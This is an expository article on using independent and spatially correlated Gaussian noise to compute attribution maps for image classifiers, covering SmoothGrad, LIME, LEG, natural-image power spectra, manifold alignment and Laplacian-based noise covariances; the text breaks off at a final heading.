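# Spatially correlated and independent Gaussian noise for measuring an image classifier's sensitivity

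## How does adding noise show what a classifier is sensitive to?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a score for each label in a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "ice cream". The score alone doesn't show which parts of the picture produced it. Attribution methods try to show this by producing an attribution map, an image-shaped array with one number for each pixel (or small patch of pixels) that expresses the effect of that spot on the score. A developer can use the map to check, for instance, whether a network that correctly labels cows responds to the cow or to the grass it stands on.

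One family of methods builds the sensitivity map from random noise. The analyst adds a little noise to the picture, runs the classifier, and repeats this many times with new noise. If the output tends to change when a particular pixel changes, the classifier is sensitive to that pixel. The analyst has to decide how strong the noise should be and whether it should be correlated between neighboring pixels. Most researchers have focused on strength and used independent noise at each pixel. A few have used correlated noise, which can produce different maps and require different amounts of computation.

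### Images, scores and gradients

An image is a vector x of p numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit with 28 by 28 pixels has p = 784. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has p = 150,528. The classifier is a function f that maps such a vector to a single number, usually the score or probability of one class. This number can also be a difference between classes. For example, using the probability of "9" minus the probability of "7" produces a map of what separates the two digits. The picture under study is x₀.

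The gradient of f at x₀, written ∇f(x₀), is the vector of its p partial derivatives. Its jth entry is the rate at which the score changes when pixel j changes by a tiny amount and every other pixel stays fixed. For a small enough change z to the image,

f(x₀ + z) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)ᵀz,

where ∇f(x₀)ᵀz means: multiply each pixel's change by its partial derivative and add up the products. Rearranged into the shape of the picture, the gradient is the simplest attribution map there is.

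### Gaussian noise on two pixels

The noise z is also a vector of p numbers. In a multivariate Gaussian with mean zero, each pixel's noise follows a bell curve centered at zero, and a p × p covariance matrix Σ determines the rest of the distribution. The diagonal of Σ contains the variances, which measure how much each pixel's noise varies. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of the noise at pixels i and j, the average of the product zᵢzⱼ. It is positive when the two pixels tend to move in the same direction and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Dividing a covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

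Two neighbouring pixels are enough to see what this does. Suppose each gets noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels.

| Correlation | Covariance | Typical change in the pair's average brightness | Typical change in the difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| −0.9 | −90 | 2.2 | 19.5 |

Each pixel has the same distribution in all three rows. With positive correlation, the two pixels mostly brighten and darken together. With negative correlation, one tends to brighten as the other darkens, so their average brightness changes little while the contrast between them varies widely. A classifier that responds to the edge between the two pixels would react more than four times as strongly to the noise in the last row as to that in the first. Across a whole image, positive correlation between neighbours gives smooth noise with soft blotches,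 and negative correlation gives checkerboard noise. The middle row is independent noise, also known as white noise. Its covariance matrix is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, so every pixel has variance σ² and the covariance between any two pixels is zero.

### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

Adding noise to clean up an attribution map goes back to Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. Plain gradient maps roughly pick out the right object but are covered in speckle, with high values at pixels that look randomly chosen. They attributed this to the derivative of the network's score, which fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they moved one image a very short way in a random direction. A person could not tell the first picture from the last, and the network classified every picture on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single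 pixel's red, green and blue values changed markedly, even relative to the largest entry of the whole gradient. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so f has kinks where the gradient can jump.

A made-up image with a single pixel, x, shows how much averaging over noise can matter. Let the score be f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x), a steady rise with a fine ripple on top. The derivative at x = 0 is 1 + 5 = 6, but over many ripples the score rises by only about 1 per unit. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 1.00002, because the ripple's contribution almost entirely cancels out.

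SmoothGrad does the same with p pixels. It draws n noise vectors z₁ to zₙ, adds each one to the image, computes the gradient at every noisy copy, and takes the mean:

(1/n) [∇f(x₀ + z₁) + … + ∇f(x₀ + zₙ)].

The result is the smoothed gradient. Smilkov and colleagues tested a range of settings on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, and found that noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values struck a good balance between a sharp map and a recognisable picture. The best level varied from image to image. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody has a correct map to compare them with. They also conceded that the speckle might reflect a real dependence on scattered pixels, in which case a map without it looks better but is less accurate.

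The averaged map describes a slightly different classifier from the original, f. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, explains that the mean of the gradients is exactly the gradient of a blurred function, whose value at x is the average of f(x + z) over the noise z. This holds under mild conditions on f, and only if the gradients keep their signs. Some versions take absolute values before averaging, so the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. The covariance of the noise determines which neighbouring images f is averaged over.

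### Fitting a linear model to the outputs

Computing gradients requires access to the network's internals. A second way of using noise needs only the scores, so it also works on a classifier that someone can query but not inspect. This method records how the score changes under many perturbations, then fits a linear model to those changes. The model's coefficients, one for each feature, form the attribution map.

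*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) made this approach popular with its method LIME. For images, LIME greys out random super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, instead of adding Gaussian noise, and records the classifier's new score. After many such trials, it fits a linear model that predicts the score from which super-pixels are present. Trials that resemble the original picture count for more in the fit, and the user limits how many super-pixels may receive a nonzero coefficient. For Google's Inception network, the paper set this limit to 10, and each explanation took around ten minutes.

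Luo, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, kept the linear fit and replaced the on-off switches with continuous noise. They define the linearly estimated gradient, or LEG, as the vector g that best predicts the change in the score from the noise, in the sense of the smallest mean squared error:

minimise over g: E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀) − gᵀz)²].

Here E is the average over the noise, and z = x − x₀ is the perturbed image minus the original. (Their printed definition has x₀ − x instead, which would reverse the sign of every number in the map, but their solution requires x − x₀.) The noise may come from any continuous distribution with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, so it need not be Gaussian.

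The solution takes a few lines. Write Δ for the change in the score, f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀), and multiply out the square:

E[Δ²] − 2gᵀE[Δz] + gᵀE[zzᵀ]g.

The noise has mean zero, so E[zzᵀ] is the covariance matrix Σ. At the minimum the derivative with respect to g vanishes:

−2E[Δz] + 2Σg = 0.

Solving for g gives

g = Σ⁻¹E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀))z].

Because Σ is positive definite, this minimum is unique. The average E[Δz] measures how the change in the score covaries with the noise at each pixel. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then removes the part that comes only from a pixel's correlation with other pixels. For example, suppose the two pixels from before have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the classifier's score rises by 3 for each unit of the first pixel and doesn't depend on the second. Then E[Δz] is (3, 2.7), so the second pixel looks nearly as important as the first, only because their noise is correlated.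 Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives the correct answer, (3, 0). With independent noise, there are no correlations to remove, and multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is the same as dividing by σ².

In practice one replaces the average over all possible noise with an average over n draws. If yᵢ = f(x₀ + zᵢ) − f(x₀) is the change in the score on the ith run, the estimate is

ĝ = Σ⁻¹ · (1/n)(y₁z₁ + … + yₙzₙ).

Because the analyst chose Σ, the formula can use it directly and give an answer for any n, though a very rough one when n is small. An ordinary least-squares fit would estimate the covariance matrix from the same n draws, and that estimate has no inverse unless n is at least p, which is more than 150,000 for a colour photograph.

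Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, derived the same expression starting from LIME. They dropped LIME's weighting and its limit on the number of features, drew Gaussian noise around the input, and fitted a linear model with an intercept. They also proved that the regression coefficients and the smoothed gradient are equal on average for Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance Σ.

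The two methods converge at different speeds, however, because each gradient provides p numbers, one per input feature, while each score provides only one. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds on the number of draws that guarantees a given accuracy, which grow with log p for the smoothed gradient and p log p for the regression. Their experiments needed far fewer draws than the bounds suggest, and the two methods agreed after about 100 perturbations on all three datasets. Those datasets had only 2 to 15 features, though, so the result is little evidence about photographs. Luo and colleagues considered the plain estimate's slow convergence a serious practical limit, and they also propose LEG-TV, a version with a smoothness penalty on the map.

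The strength of the noise sets the size of the neighbourhood that the linear model covers. As the variance shrinks towards zero, LEG approaches the ordinary gradient, provided f is smooth near x₀. In a real network, noise that is too weak barely changes the predictions, so the estimated map is close to zero. Very strong noise hides the image, and the fit then describes how the classifier responds to noise. Luo and colleagues chose σ of about 0.02 after trying various sizes on many images. This σ multiplies a correlated covariance matrix they designed, so it is not the standard deviation of a single pixel and can't be compared directly with the 10 to 20% used for SmoothGrad.

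### The usual choice of covariance

Neither approach requires independent noise. The regression formula contains a general Σ, and gradients can be averaged over noise of any shape. Yet Luo and colleagues observe that most perturbation-based attribution methods set Σ = σ²I. Agarwal and colleagues prove their main theorem for every invertible Σ but use σ²I in their experiments, as is standard in practice.

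Recent papers still use independent Gaussian noise. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) look for the regions of training images that most influenced a network's prediction on a test image. They reduce noise in their maps by averaging over 50 copies with independent Gaussian noise at 10% of the pixel range, nearly the same settings as SmoothGrad in 2017. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, includes SmoothGrad as a baseline with 50 copies, σ = 0.15 and covariance σ²I.

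Bacha and George test the settings they inherit, comparing maps for five noise levels from 0 to 0.5 and for 1 to 100 copies. They justify averaging by pointing to the erratic gradients of networks with kinks, but they don't explain why neighbouring pixels should vary independently. Neither do Smilkov and colleagues, whose formula specifies the noise by a single standard deviation. Convenience probably explains much of the choice. Independent noise has one number to set, whereas a full covariance matrix for a 224 by 224 colour photograph has about 11.3 billion distinct entries, which nobody can set without assuming something about how pixels relate to one another. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of the perturbations among the five choices that define an attribution method, and they ask authors to report it with the map.

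## Why is independent pixel noise unlike natural images, and does that matter?

In a photograph, a pixel's value is largely predictable from its neighbours. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, a preprint about image generators, illustrates this with a bet. A gambler has a large collection of greyscale photographs. Someone picks one at random, tells him the positions of two pixels and the brightness of the first, and asks him to bet on the brightness of the second. If the two are far apart, he can do little better than guess the average, but if they are a few pixels apart, a bright first pixel makes a bright second one likely, since both may belong to the same patch of sky. In independent noise, knowing the first pixel's brightness would not help him at any distance.

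Huang and Mumford (1999), in *Statistics of Natural Images and Models*, measured the effect on about 4,000 photographs of 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, using the logarithm of brightness. A pixel's value had a standard deviation of 0.79 around the average of its picture, but the difference between two horizontal neighbours had a standard deviation of only 0.26. These two numbers imply a correlation. If two pixels each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

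0.26² = 2 × 0.79² × (1 − ρ),

which gives ρ ≈ 0.95. Independent noise with the same spread at each pixel would have neighbour differences of about 1.12, more than four times as large as those in the photographs.

### The power spectrum of photographs

The correlation between neighbouring pixels is only one of many entries in a covariance matrix. A power spectrum summarises the whole matrix if the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, which is roughly true across large collections of photographs. Any picture is a sum of striped waves of light and dark, each with a frequency, a direction and an amplitude. The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude of its wave. Low frequencies contain broad shading, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high frequencies contain fine texture and the sharpness of edges. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the highest horizontal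 frequency is 112 cycles per picture width, at which light and dark columns alternate.

The classic measurement of how amplitude varies with spatial frequency in natural images is in Field (1987), *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*. Field digitised six photographs of scenery in England and Greece, without buildings or roads, at 256 by 256 pixels. In all six, amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Each doubling of the frequency quarters the power of a single wave, but each octave (a doubling of frequency) contains four times as many waves as the one below, so every octave holds about the same total power. Field noted that this would be expected if the balance of power across frequencies did not depend on the viewer's distance from the scene. He acknowledged that six pictures might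 be a biased sample, and named a field of grass and the night sky as likely exceptions.

Larger collections have confirmed the pattern, with some variation in steepness. Simoncelli and Olshausen's review, *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (2001), put the typical exponent near 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) also found about 2, in patches of 128 by 128 pixels. Over distances of 4 to 32 pixels, Huang and Mumford's data imply an exponent of 1.81, the same value that the physicist Daniel Ruderman had obtained from other photographs. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), Ruderman's exponent hardly changed when he reduced every pixel to black or white. The exponent differs slightly between pictures, between land and water, and between natural and man-made scenes, as *Dead leaves and the dirty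 ground* (2012) notes, and mammograms typically have a steeper spectrum. Randono's fit to STL10, a set of small photographs common in machine learning, is much steeper, at about 1/f³. In all of these measurements, power falls as spatial frequency rises, but the rate varies enough that "natural" noise has no single correct spectrum.

White noise has equal average power at every frequency. The table shows how the power of a 224 by 224 greyscale image is distributed across frequencies, excluding average brightness. The right-hand column is calculated from an exact 1/f² rule.

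| Cycles across the picture | Independent noise | 1/f² spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| below 7 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 7 to 14 | 0.9% | 13% |
| 14 to 28 | 3.7% | 13% |
| 28 to 56 | 14.7% | 13% |
| 56 to 112 | 58.9% | 13% |
| above 112 (diagonal waves only) | 21.5% | 2% |

White noise has about 5% of its power below 28 cycles per image, a quarter of the highest horizontal or vertical frequency. An image whose power falls as 1/f² has about 71% of its power there.

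### How faint noise moves an image far

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space of p = 150,528 dimensions. If its values run from 0 to 1, independent noise with σ = 0.1 looks like mild grain. The expected squared length of the noise vector is pσ² = 1,505, so the noise moves the picture a distance of about 38.8. Nearly every draw comes within 0.2 of that figure, because the random variations average out over so many pixels. Changing about 500 pixels, a block of roughly 22 by 22, from pure black to pure white would move the picture equally far.

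Whether a change looks natural depends on its direction, not just its length. Brightening every value by exactly 0.1 also moves the picture by 38.8, but the result looks like the same photograph with a slightly longer exposure. Suppose that the natural changes to a picture span k directions out of p. Independent noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so on average kσ² of its total squared length pσ² lies in the natural directions, a share of k/p. For k = 1,000, that share is 0.7%. The noise then moves the picture by about 3.2 along natural directions and by about 38.7 at right angles to them.

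Noise in unnatural directions can cause most of the variation in a classifier's output. For weak noise, the variance of the score is σ² times the squared length of the gradient, so each direction contributes in proportion to the square of the slope along it. If the slope is ten times as steep along each of the 1,000 natural directions as along each of the other 149,528, the natural directions contribute 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 units of variance and the rest contribute 149,528. Changes that no photograph would show then account for 60% of the variance, because the unnatural directions are so numerous, even though each has a tiny effect.

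Assuming that natural images vary along a fixed number of directions is a simplification. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) measured the variance of face photographs, and of patches from ImageNet photographs, along each principal direction of their covariance. The variances fell roughly as a power law, with no clear break between directions that matter and directions that don't. For a 1/f² spectrum, *How Many Directions Must a Truncated Diffusion Sampler Retain?* (2026) derives that the ith largest variance falls roughly as 1/i. Under this rule, the first 1,000 directions hold about 66% of the variation among greyscale photographs with 50,176 pixels, compared with 2% of the variation in independent noise. Photographs and independent noise therefore still differ without a cut-off, though less than they would if photographs varied along only 1,000 directions.

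### Attribution maps and natural directions

Many researchers think that real photographs occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space, called the natural image manifold. At any picture, the small changes that stay within this region form a flat set of directions called the tangent space. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* that the more of an attribution map lies in the tangent space, the more structured and explanatory it is. Their hypothesis is about the map, whereas the calculation above is about the noise. We can measure how much of either lies in the tangent space, but an unnatural perturbation and an unnatural map are separate problems.

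Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues made datasets whose manifold they knew. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits. Such an autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses a picture into a few numbers and one that rebuilds the picture from them. They then generated new digits of 32 by 32 pixels, each from 10 random numbers. The derivatives of the rebuilding network give the exact 10 tangent directions at each digit. They trained a classifier on these digits and computed its attribution maps. For data that 10 numbers cannot describe, they used an autoencoder's reconstructions of the real pictures. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the autoencoder used 144 numbers per picture. They also tested handwritten letters, enlarged digits, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

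Their measure is the length of the map's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the length of the whole map. On the small digits, a random map would score about √(10/1,024) ≈ 0.1, while the plain gradient averaged 0.31 and a variant that multiplies each partial derivative by the pixel's value averaged 0.40. The plain gradient scored clearly above random on all six datasets. SmoothGrad scored highest of the four methods on the letters, the X-rays and the retinal photographs. The paper is inconsistent about the small digits. According to one passage, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient on every dataset, but according to another, it did not on the small digits.

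SmoothGrad's good scores are a little surprising, because its noise is independent and lies almost entirely off the manifold. A plausible reason is that the off-manifold part of the gradient varies between noisy copies and largely cancels in the average, as the ripple did in the one-pixel example, so the resulting map need not be unnatural.

A user study by Bordt and colleagues supports the link between alignment and appearance. They showed people pairs of images without telling them about attribution. In 600 comparisons on digits, participants picked the part of a map inside the tangent space as more structured 580 times, and never the part outside it. Between two whole maps of the same digit, they preferred the better aligned one by 315 to 143. On CIFAR-10, they said 217 times that the better aligned method highlighted the object more clearly, and 36 times that the plain gradient did.

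These votes show that people see shapes in aligned maps, but they don't test whether the maps describe the classifier. As Bordt and colleagues point out, a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured but has nothing to do with the network, so alignment can be at most a necessary condition for a good map. They also prove that a classifier can make no errors and still have gradients that lie inside the tangent space for almost half of the pictures and at right angles to it for almost another half, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment.

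### Classifiers off the manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) analyses how a classifier's gradient determines its response to weak noise. In the limit of weak independent noise, the share of the score's mean squared change that comes from the noise's off-manifold part equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold (their first theorem). For the artificial digits, a gradient with 0.31 of its length in the tangent space has about a tenth of its squared length there, so roughly nine-tenths of that classifier's mean squared response to weak independent noise would come from changes that turn a digit into something other than a digit.

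In the main experiment, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the tangent space of CIFAR-10 pictures with an autoencoder, drew random noise, and split it into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. They applied each part separately to standard ResNet18 networks and measured how far the vector of class probabilities moved. They repeated the procedure across 10 random seeds and three methods of training for robustness, at several strengths. The methods were penalising large gradients, training on noisy pictures, and training on perturbations chosen to fool the network.

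Networks with little or no robustness training responded more to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the training grew stronger, the off-manifold response fell steadily until it was smaller than the on-manifold response, which stayed about the same. Still stronger training also reduced the on-manifold response, and accuracy dropped steeply along with it. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at an intermediate training strength, where the network was accurate and responded little to off-manifold noise. All three training methods produced this pattern, which Srinivas and colleagues concede they cannot rigorously explain. They measured the gradients' similarity to natural image structure against a diffusion model, an image generator, as a stand-in for an ideal classifier.

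The comparison for ordinary networks used perturbations of a fixed size, but it is unclear from the description whether the size was fixed before or after splitting the noise into on-manifold and off-manifold parts. If it was before, the off-manifold part was much longer, and some of its larger effect comes from its length. Bordt and colleagues' gradients on CIFAR-10 leaned slightly towards the tangent space, which suggests that networks would respond more to the on-manifold part if both parts were weak and equally long. This uncertainty hardly matters for independent noise as analysts use it, which includes the long off-manifold part, but it does matter for the stronger claim that ordinary networks are inherently more sensitive to unnatural changes.

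More recent papers use the geometry for other purposes. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, defines a score that measures what share of a change's squared length lies in the tangent space. It applies this score to counterfactual explanations, which are altered versions of a picture that would receive a different label.

### Should a map describe behaviour on unnatural images?

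Suppose a picture has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, which are equal in every photograph. A classifier that computes 3x₁ and one that computes 103x₁ − 100x₂ then give the same score on every photograph, so no test on real pictures can tell them apart. Independent noise distinguishes them because it yields the map (3, 0) for the first and (103, −100) for the second.

Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, and later Hase and colleagues (2021), argue that a model's outputs on unnatural inputs are misleading because the model is extrapolating. On this view, the large numbers in the second map are accidental, because the network never saw images with independent pixel noise in training, so nothing pushed its scores on them towards sensible values. Sarpong and Commey agree in their survey. They recommend restricting perturbations to the manifold of natural images, for instance with a generative model that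 fills in plausible content, but note the drawback that this second model also needs checking.

The objection matters in practice. In the shorter version of their paper, published in 2023, Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers manipulated a network's explanations by changing its behaviour only outside the manifold. They add that projecting the explanations back onto the manifold defends against this. Someone could use such a manipulation to make a biased classifier look unbiased. Unnatural inputs may also reduce the reliability of the usual tests of attribution maps, which alter the pixels a map ranks highest and record how the score changes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests of this kind often do not reliably distinguish valid attribution methods from randomly generated maps.

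On the opposing view, an attribution map should describe the function the network computes, including the parts nobody intended. Chen and colleagues (2020) put the choice in their title, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. The second classifier's output does jump by 10.3 when the first pixel alone brightens by 0.1, and a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack could brighten that pixel alone. Srinivas and colleagues' result for ordinary networks concerns behaviour off the manifold, so perturbations confined to the manifold would have missed it. Smilkov and colleagues' worry that the speckle SmoothGrad removed might be real is also consistent with this view.

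Staying on the manifold has another drawback. If two pixels always change together, natural perturbations show only that the score rises by 3 when both rise by 1. The maps (3, 0), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and even (103, −100) all fit this equally well. To divide the credit between the pixels, the analyst needs either an unnatural image in which they differ or an assumption about how to divide it. Real neighbouring pixels have a correlation of about 0.95 rather than 1, so natural images do contain some information about their separate effects. But noise with the same correlation puts only 2.5% of the pair's variance in the direction in which they change oppositely.

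Bordt and colleagues hold that an explanation must both depend on the model and lie in the tangent space, so they would reject a map's off-manifold part even where the network responds strongly to it. This requirement defines what counts as an explanation, and their experiments can't prove it. The experiments show only that people find the part in the tangent space easier to read.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the question is specific. A developer who wants to know whether the cow or the grass determines the label in ordinary photographs has good reason to avoid noise that is 99% unlike anything in a photograph. One who wants to know whether sensor grain could change the label should use independent noise, which imitates that grain fairly well. It would be a mistake to use a map made for the second purpose to answer the first question.

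### Noise with the covariance of photographs

An obvious compromise is Gaussian noise with the same covariance as natural images. Randono proposes it for image generators under the name "cloud noise". It looks like clouds, with soft light and dark patches of all sizes and no recognizable objects.

Simoncelli and Olshausen show a sample of Gaussian noise with a natural spectrum, which has the right correlations but no edges or contours. They also flattened a photograph's spectrum, which removes the correlations between pixels, and its lines, edges and contours were still easy to see. The structure that makes a scene recognisable therefore lies mostly outside the covariance matrix, in relations among many pixels at once. Huang and Mumford measured the differences between neighbouring pixels and found a kurtosis of 17.4, although they warn that a few outliers can shift this number a lot. Kurtosis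 is high when most values are tiny and a few are very large, as happens in photographs because they contain broad even surfaces with abrupt jumps at their borders. Every Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, whatever its covariance, so no choice of Σ can reproduce this pattern in Gaussian noise.

The way photographs vary as a collection also differs from the way one photograph can change. A picture shifted sideways by a small fraction of a pixel is as natural as the original. The change at each pixel is approximately the size of the shift times the horizontal slope of the brightness there, and taking the slope multiplies each wave's amplitude by its horizontal frequency. If the picture's amplitudes fall as 1/f, the amplitudes of the change are therefore constant along any given direction. The change has as much power at high frequencies as at low ones, much like white noise, but it lies along the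 edges of the objects in the picture and moves them all together. Cloud noise has the spectrum of a whole photograph but contains no such movement. It is probably closer to a change in shading or lighting, which alters broad areas gradually, than to an animal turning its head.

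## How is smooth noise built from a smoothness assumption?

Cloud noise takes its covariance from measurements of photographs. An analyst can get similar noise without measurements by assuming that a plausible change to a picture differs little between neighbouring pixels. Applying the smoothness assumption to the attribution map instead of the perturbed image leads to the opposite kind of noise.

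### From neighbour differences to a covariance matrix

The difference matrix D turns the noise z into a list of differences between neighbours. It has one row for each pair of adjacent pixels, with a 1 for one pixel, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. A 28 by 28 digit has 1,512 such pairs and a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 99,904. The sum of the squared differences is

(Dz)ᵀ(Dz) = zᵀDᵀDz = zᵀLz,

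where L = DᵀD is the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal entries count each pixel's neighbours (four inside the picture, three at an edge, two in a corner). Off the diagonal it has −1 for adjacent pixels and 0 for all others.

Giving z a density proportional to exp(−½ zᵀLz) turns the smoothness assumption into a probability distribution. Brightening a 10 by 10 block of pixels by one unit changes only the 40 differences along its border, which multiplies the density by e⁻²⁰. Brightening 100 isolated pixels by the same amount changes 400 differences and multiplies the density by e⁻²⁰⁰.

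A Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z). Comparing the two formulas shows that L is in the place of Σ⁻¹, which statisticians call the precision matrix, so the covariance should be the inverse of L.

L has no inverse. Adding the same constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, so L1 = 0, where 1 is the vector of ones. The density is therefore the same at z and at z plus any constant, so its total over all possible z is infinite. Bolin, Braunsteins and colleagues (2025) study such distributions, called intrinsic, in *Intrinsic Whittle-Matérn Fields and Sparse Spatial Extremes*. The differences between pixels have an ordinary Gaussian distribution, but the overall level has no proper distribution. A statistician can use an intrinsic distribution to leave the average level open, but nobody can draw noise from it.

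The matrix M = L + 11ᵀ/p solves the problem by adding a penalty on average brightness:

zᵀMz = zᵀLz + p z̄²,

where z̄ is the mean of z. The mean now has variance 1/p, the same as under independent noise with variance 1, and M⁻¹ is a valid covariance matrix. There are other remedies. *A Two-Dimensional Intrinsic Gaussian Markov Random Field for Blood Pressure Data* (2021) forces the values to sum to zero, which for an image would rule out any change in average brightness. Tsuzurugi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of the Bayesian Image Restoration under Spatially Correlated Noise*, add a multiple of the identity matrix, hI, which pulls every pixel towards zero separately.

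Noise with a sparse precision matrix is a Gaussian Markov random field. According to *Sampling strategies for fast updating of Gaussian Markov random fields* (2017), Julian Besag pioneered such models in 1974 by specifying the distribution of each site given its neighbours. Under L, if we know the noise everywhere except at one inner pixel, the noise there is Gaussian, with a mean equal to the average of its four neighbours and a standard deviation of 0.5. A zero in the precision matrix means that two pixels are independent once all the others are known, but they can still be correlated through a chain of neighbours. Strictly speaking, M has no such zeros, because 11ᵀ/p adds 1/p to every entry.

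### A row of four pixels

For four pixels in a row, there are three differences, and the matrices are small enough to write out.

| Row | L | M | M⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | (1.125, 0.375, −0.125, −0.375) |
| 2 | (−1, 2, −1, 0) | (−0.75, 2.25, −0.75, 0.25) | (0.375, 0.625, 0.125, −0.125) |
| 3 | (0, −1, 2, −1) | (0.25, −0.75, 2.25, −0.75) | (−0.125, 0.125, 0.625, 0.375) |
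| 4 | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 1.25) | (−0.375, −0.125, 0.375, 1.125) |

With M⁻¹ as the covariance, neighbours have covariances of 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375 (correlations of 0.45, 0.20 and 0.45), so they tend to move together. M has −0.75 between neighbours. Luo and colleagues use M rather than its inverse as their covariance because their smoothness assumption is about the map.

*Adaptive Gaussian Markov Random Fields for Child Mortality Estimation* (2023) uses the same L for a sequence of years and describes the model as a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent Gaussian step. Noise for a row of four pixels is easy to draw by hand with such a walk, starting at zero and taking three steps with variance 1. Subtracting the mean of the four values, then adding a single Gaussian number with variance 1/4 to all four, gives noise with covariance exactly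 M⁻¹. This method doesn't extend to two dimensions, because the differences around a square of four pixels must add up to zero and so can't be independent.

The two end pixels have a correlation of −0.33 because the extra term holds the average brightness close to zero, so a bright left end usually comes with a dark right end. If we make that term ten times weaker, every entry of the covariance rises by 2.25. Neighbours then have correlations of about 0.83, and the ends have a correlation of 0.56, but the variance of each neighbour difference is still 1. The smoothness assumption determines how much neighbours differ, but the similarity of distant pixels also depends on the brightness term, which the analyst has to choose separately.

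### The same assumption on a full picture

On a square picture n pixels wide, L multiplies each cosine wave with j half-cycles across and k half-cycles down by

λ = 4 − 2cos(πj/n) − 2cos(πk/n).

For long waves, λ is close to π²(j² + k²)/n², which is proportional to the square of the frequency. Smooth noise with covariance M⁻¹ has power 1/λ, so its power falls as 1/f², as it does in photographs. The noise departs from this rule at the finest scales. The largest λ is about 8, but an exact 1/f² rule would need about 20, so the noise has roughly two and a half times as much power in the finest diagonal pattern as the rule gives.

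For a 224 by 224 greyscale picture, these formulas give an average pixel variance of 1.19 and an average variance of 0.50 for the difference between neighbours. The correlation between neighbours is therefore about 0.79, compared with about 0.95 in the photographs that Huang and Mumford measured, so this noise is visibly grainier than a photograph. A finer grid doesn't make the noise smooth, because each doubling of the picture's width adds about 0.11 to the pixel variance while the neighbour differences stay the same size. Bolin and colleagues note that the limit with infinitely small pixels has a smoothness of zero, and its values at single points have no meaning.

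A stronger assumption penalises curvature instead of slope. The precision matrix is then L², and power falls as 1/f⁴, more steeply than in typical photographs. *Statistical Denoising for single molecule fluorescence microscopic images* (2013) uses this version. It also writes its precision matrix as DᵀD, but its D is the Laplacian, so the meaning of D varies between papers.

### Kernels with a chosen correlation length

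Noise with covariance M⁻¹ has no correlation length of its own, and its broadest blotches are as wide as the picture. Adding hI, rather than 11ᵀ/p, to L gives the noise a correlation length. In a long row of pixels with precision L + hI, the correlation between pixels d apart is ρᵈ, where ρ + 1/ρ = 2 + h. With h = 0.01, ρ is 0.905, and the correlation falls to about 0.37 at 10 pixels. In general, the correlation length is about 1/√h.

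One can also write the covariance directly as a function of the distance d between two pixels. Tsuzurugi and Okada use a squared-exponential kernel, b² exp(−d²/κ²), where b² is the pixel variance and κ sets the correlation length. With their κ = 3, the correlation is 0.89 between neighbours, 0.37 at 3 pixels and 0.02 at 6. With this kernel, the noise varies extremely smoothly across the image. A wave of alternating light and dark columns has less than a billionth of the power of the broadest wave, so the noise hardly tests the classifier's response to such a pattern. The kernel also makes Σ very hard to invert on a computer, which is a problem for LEG because its formula contains Σ⁻¹.

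The Matérn family lies between these extremes. Bolin and colleagues describe it as having separate parameters for variance, correlation range and smoothness. On a pixel grid, L + hI corresponds approximately to its roughest common member in two dimensions, and (L + hI)² to a smoother one. An analyst with no reason to expect perfectly smooth changes can therefore choose a moderate smoothness setting and keep the precision matrix sparse.

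### Blurring, spectra, photographs and patches

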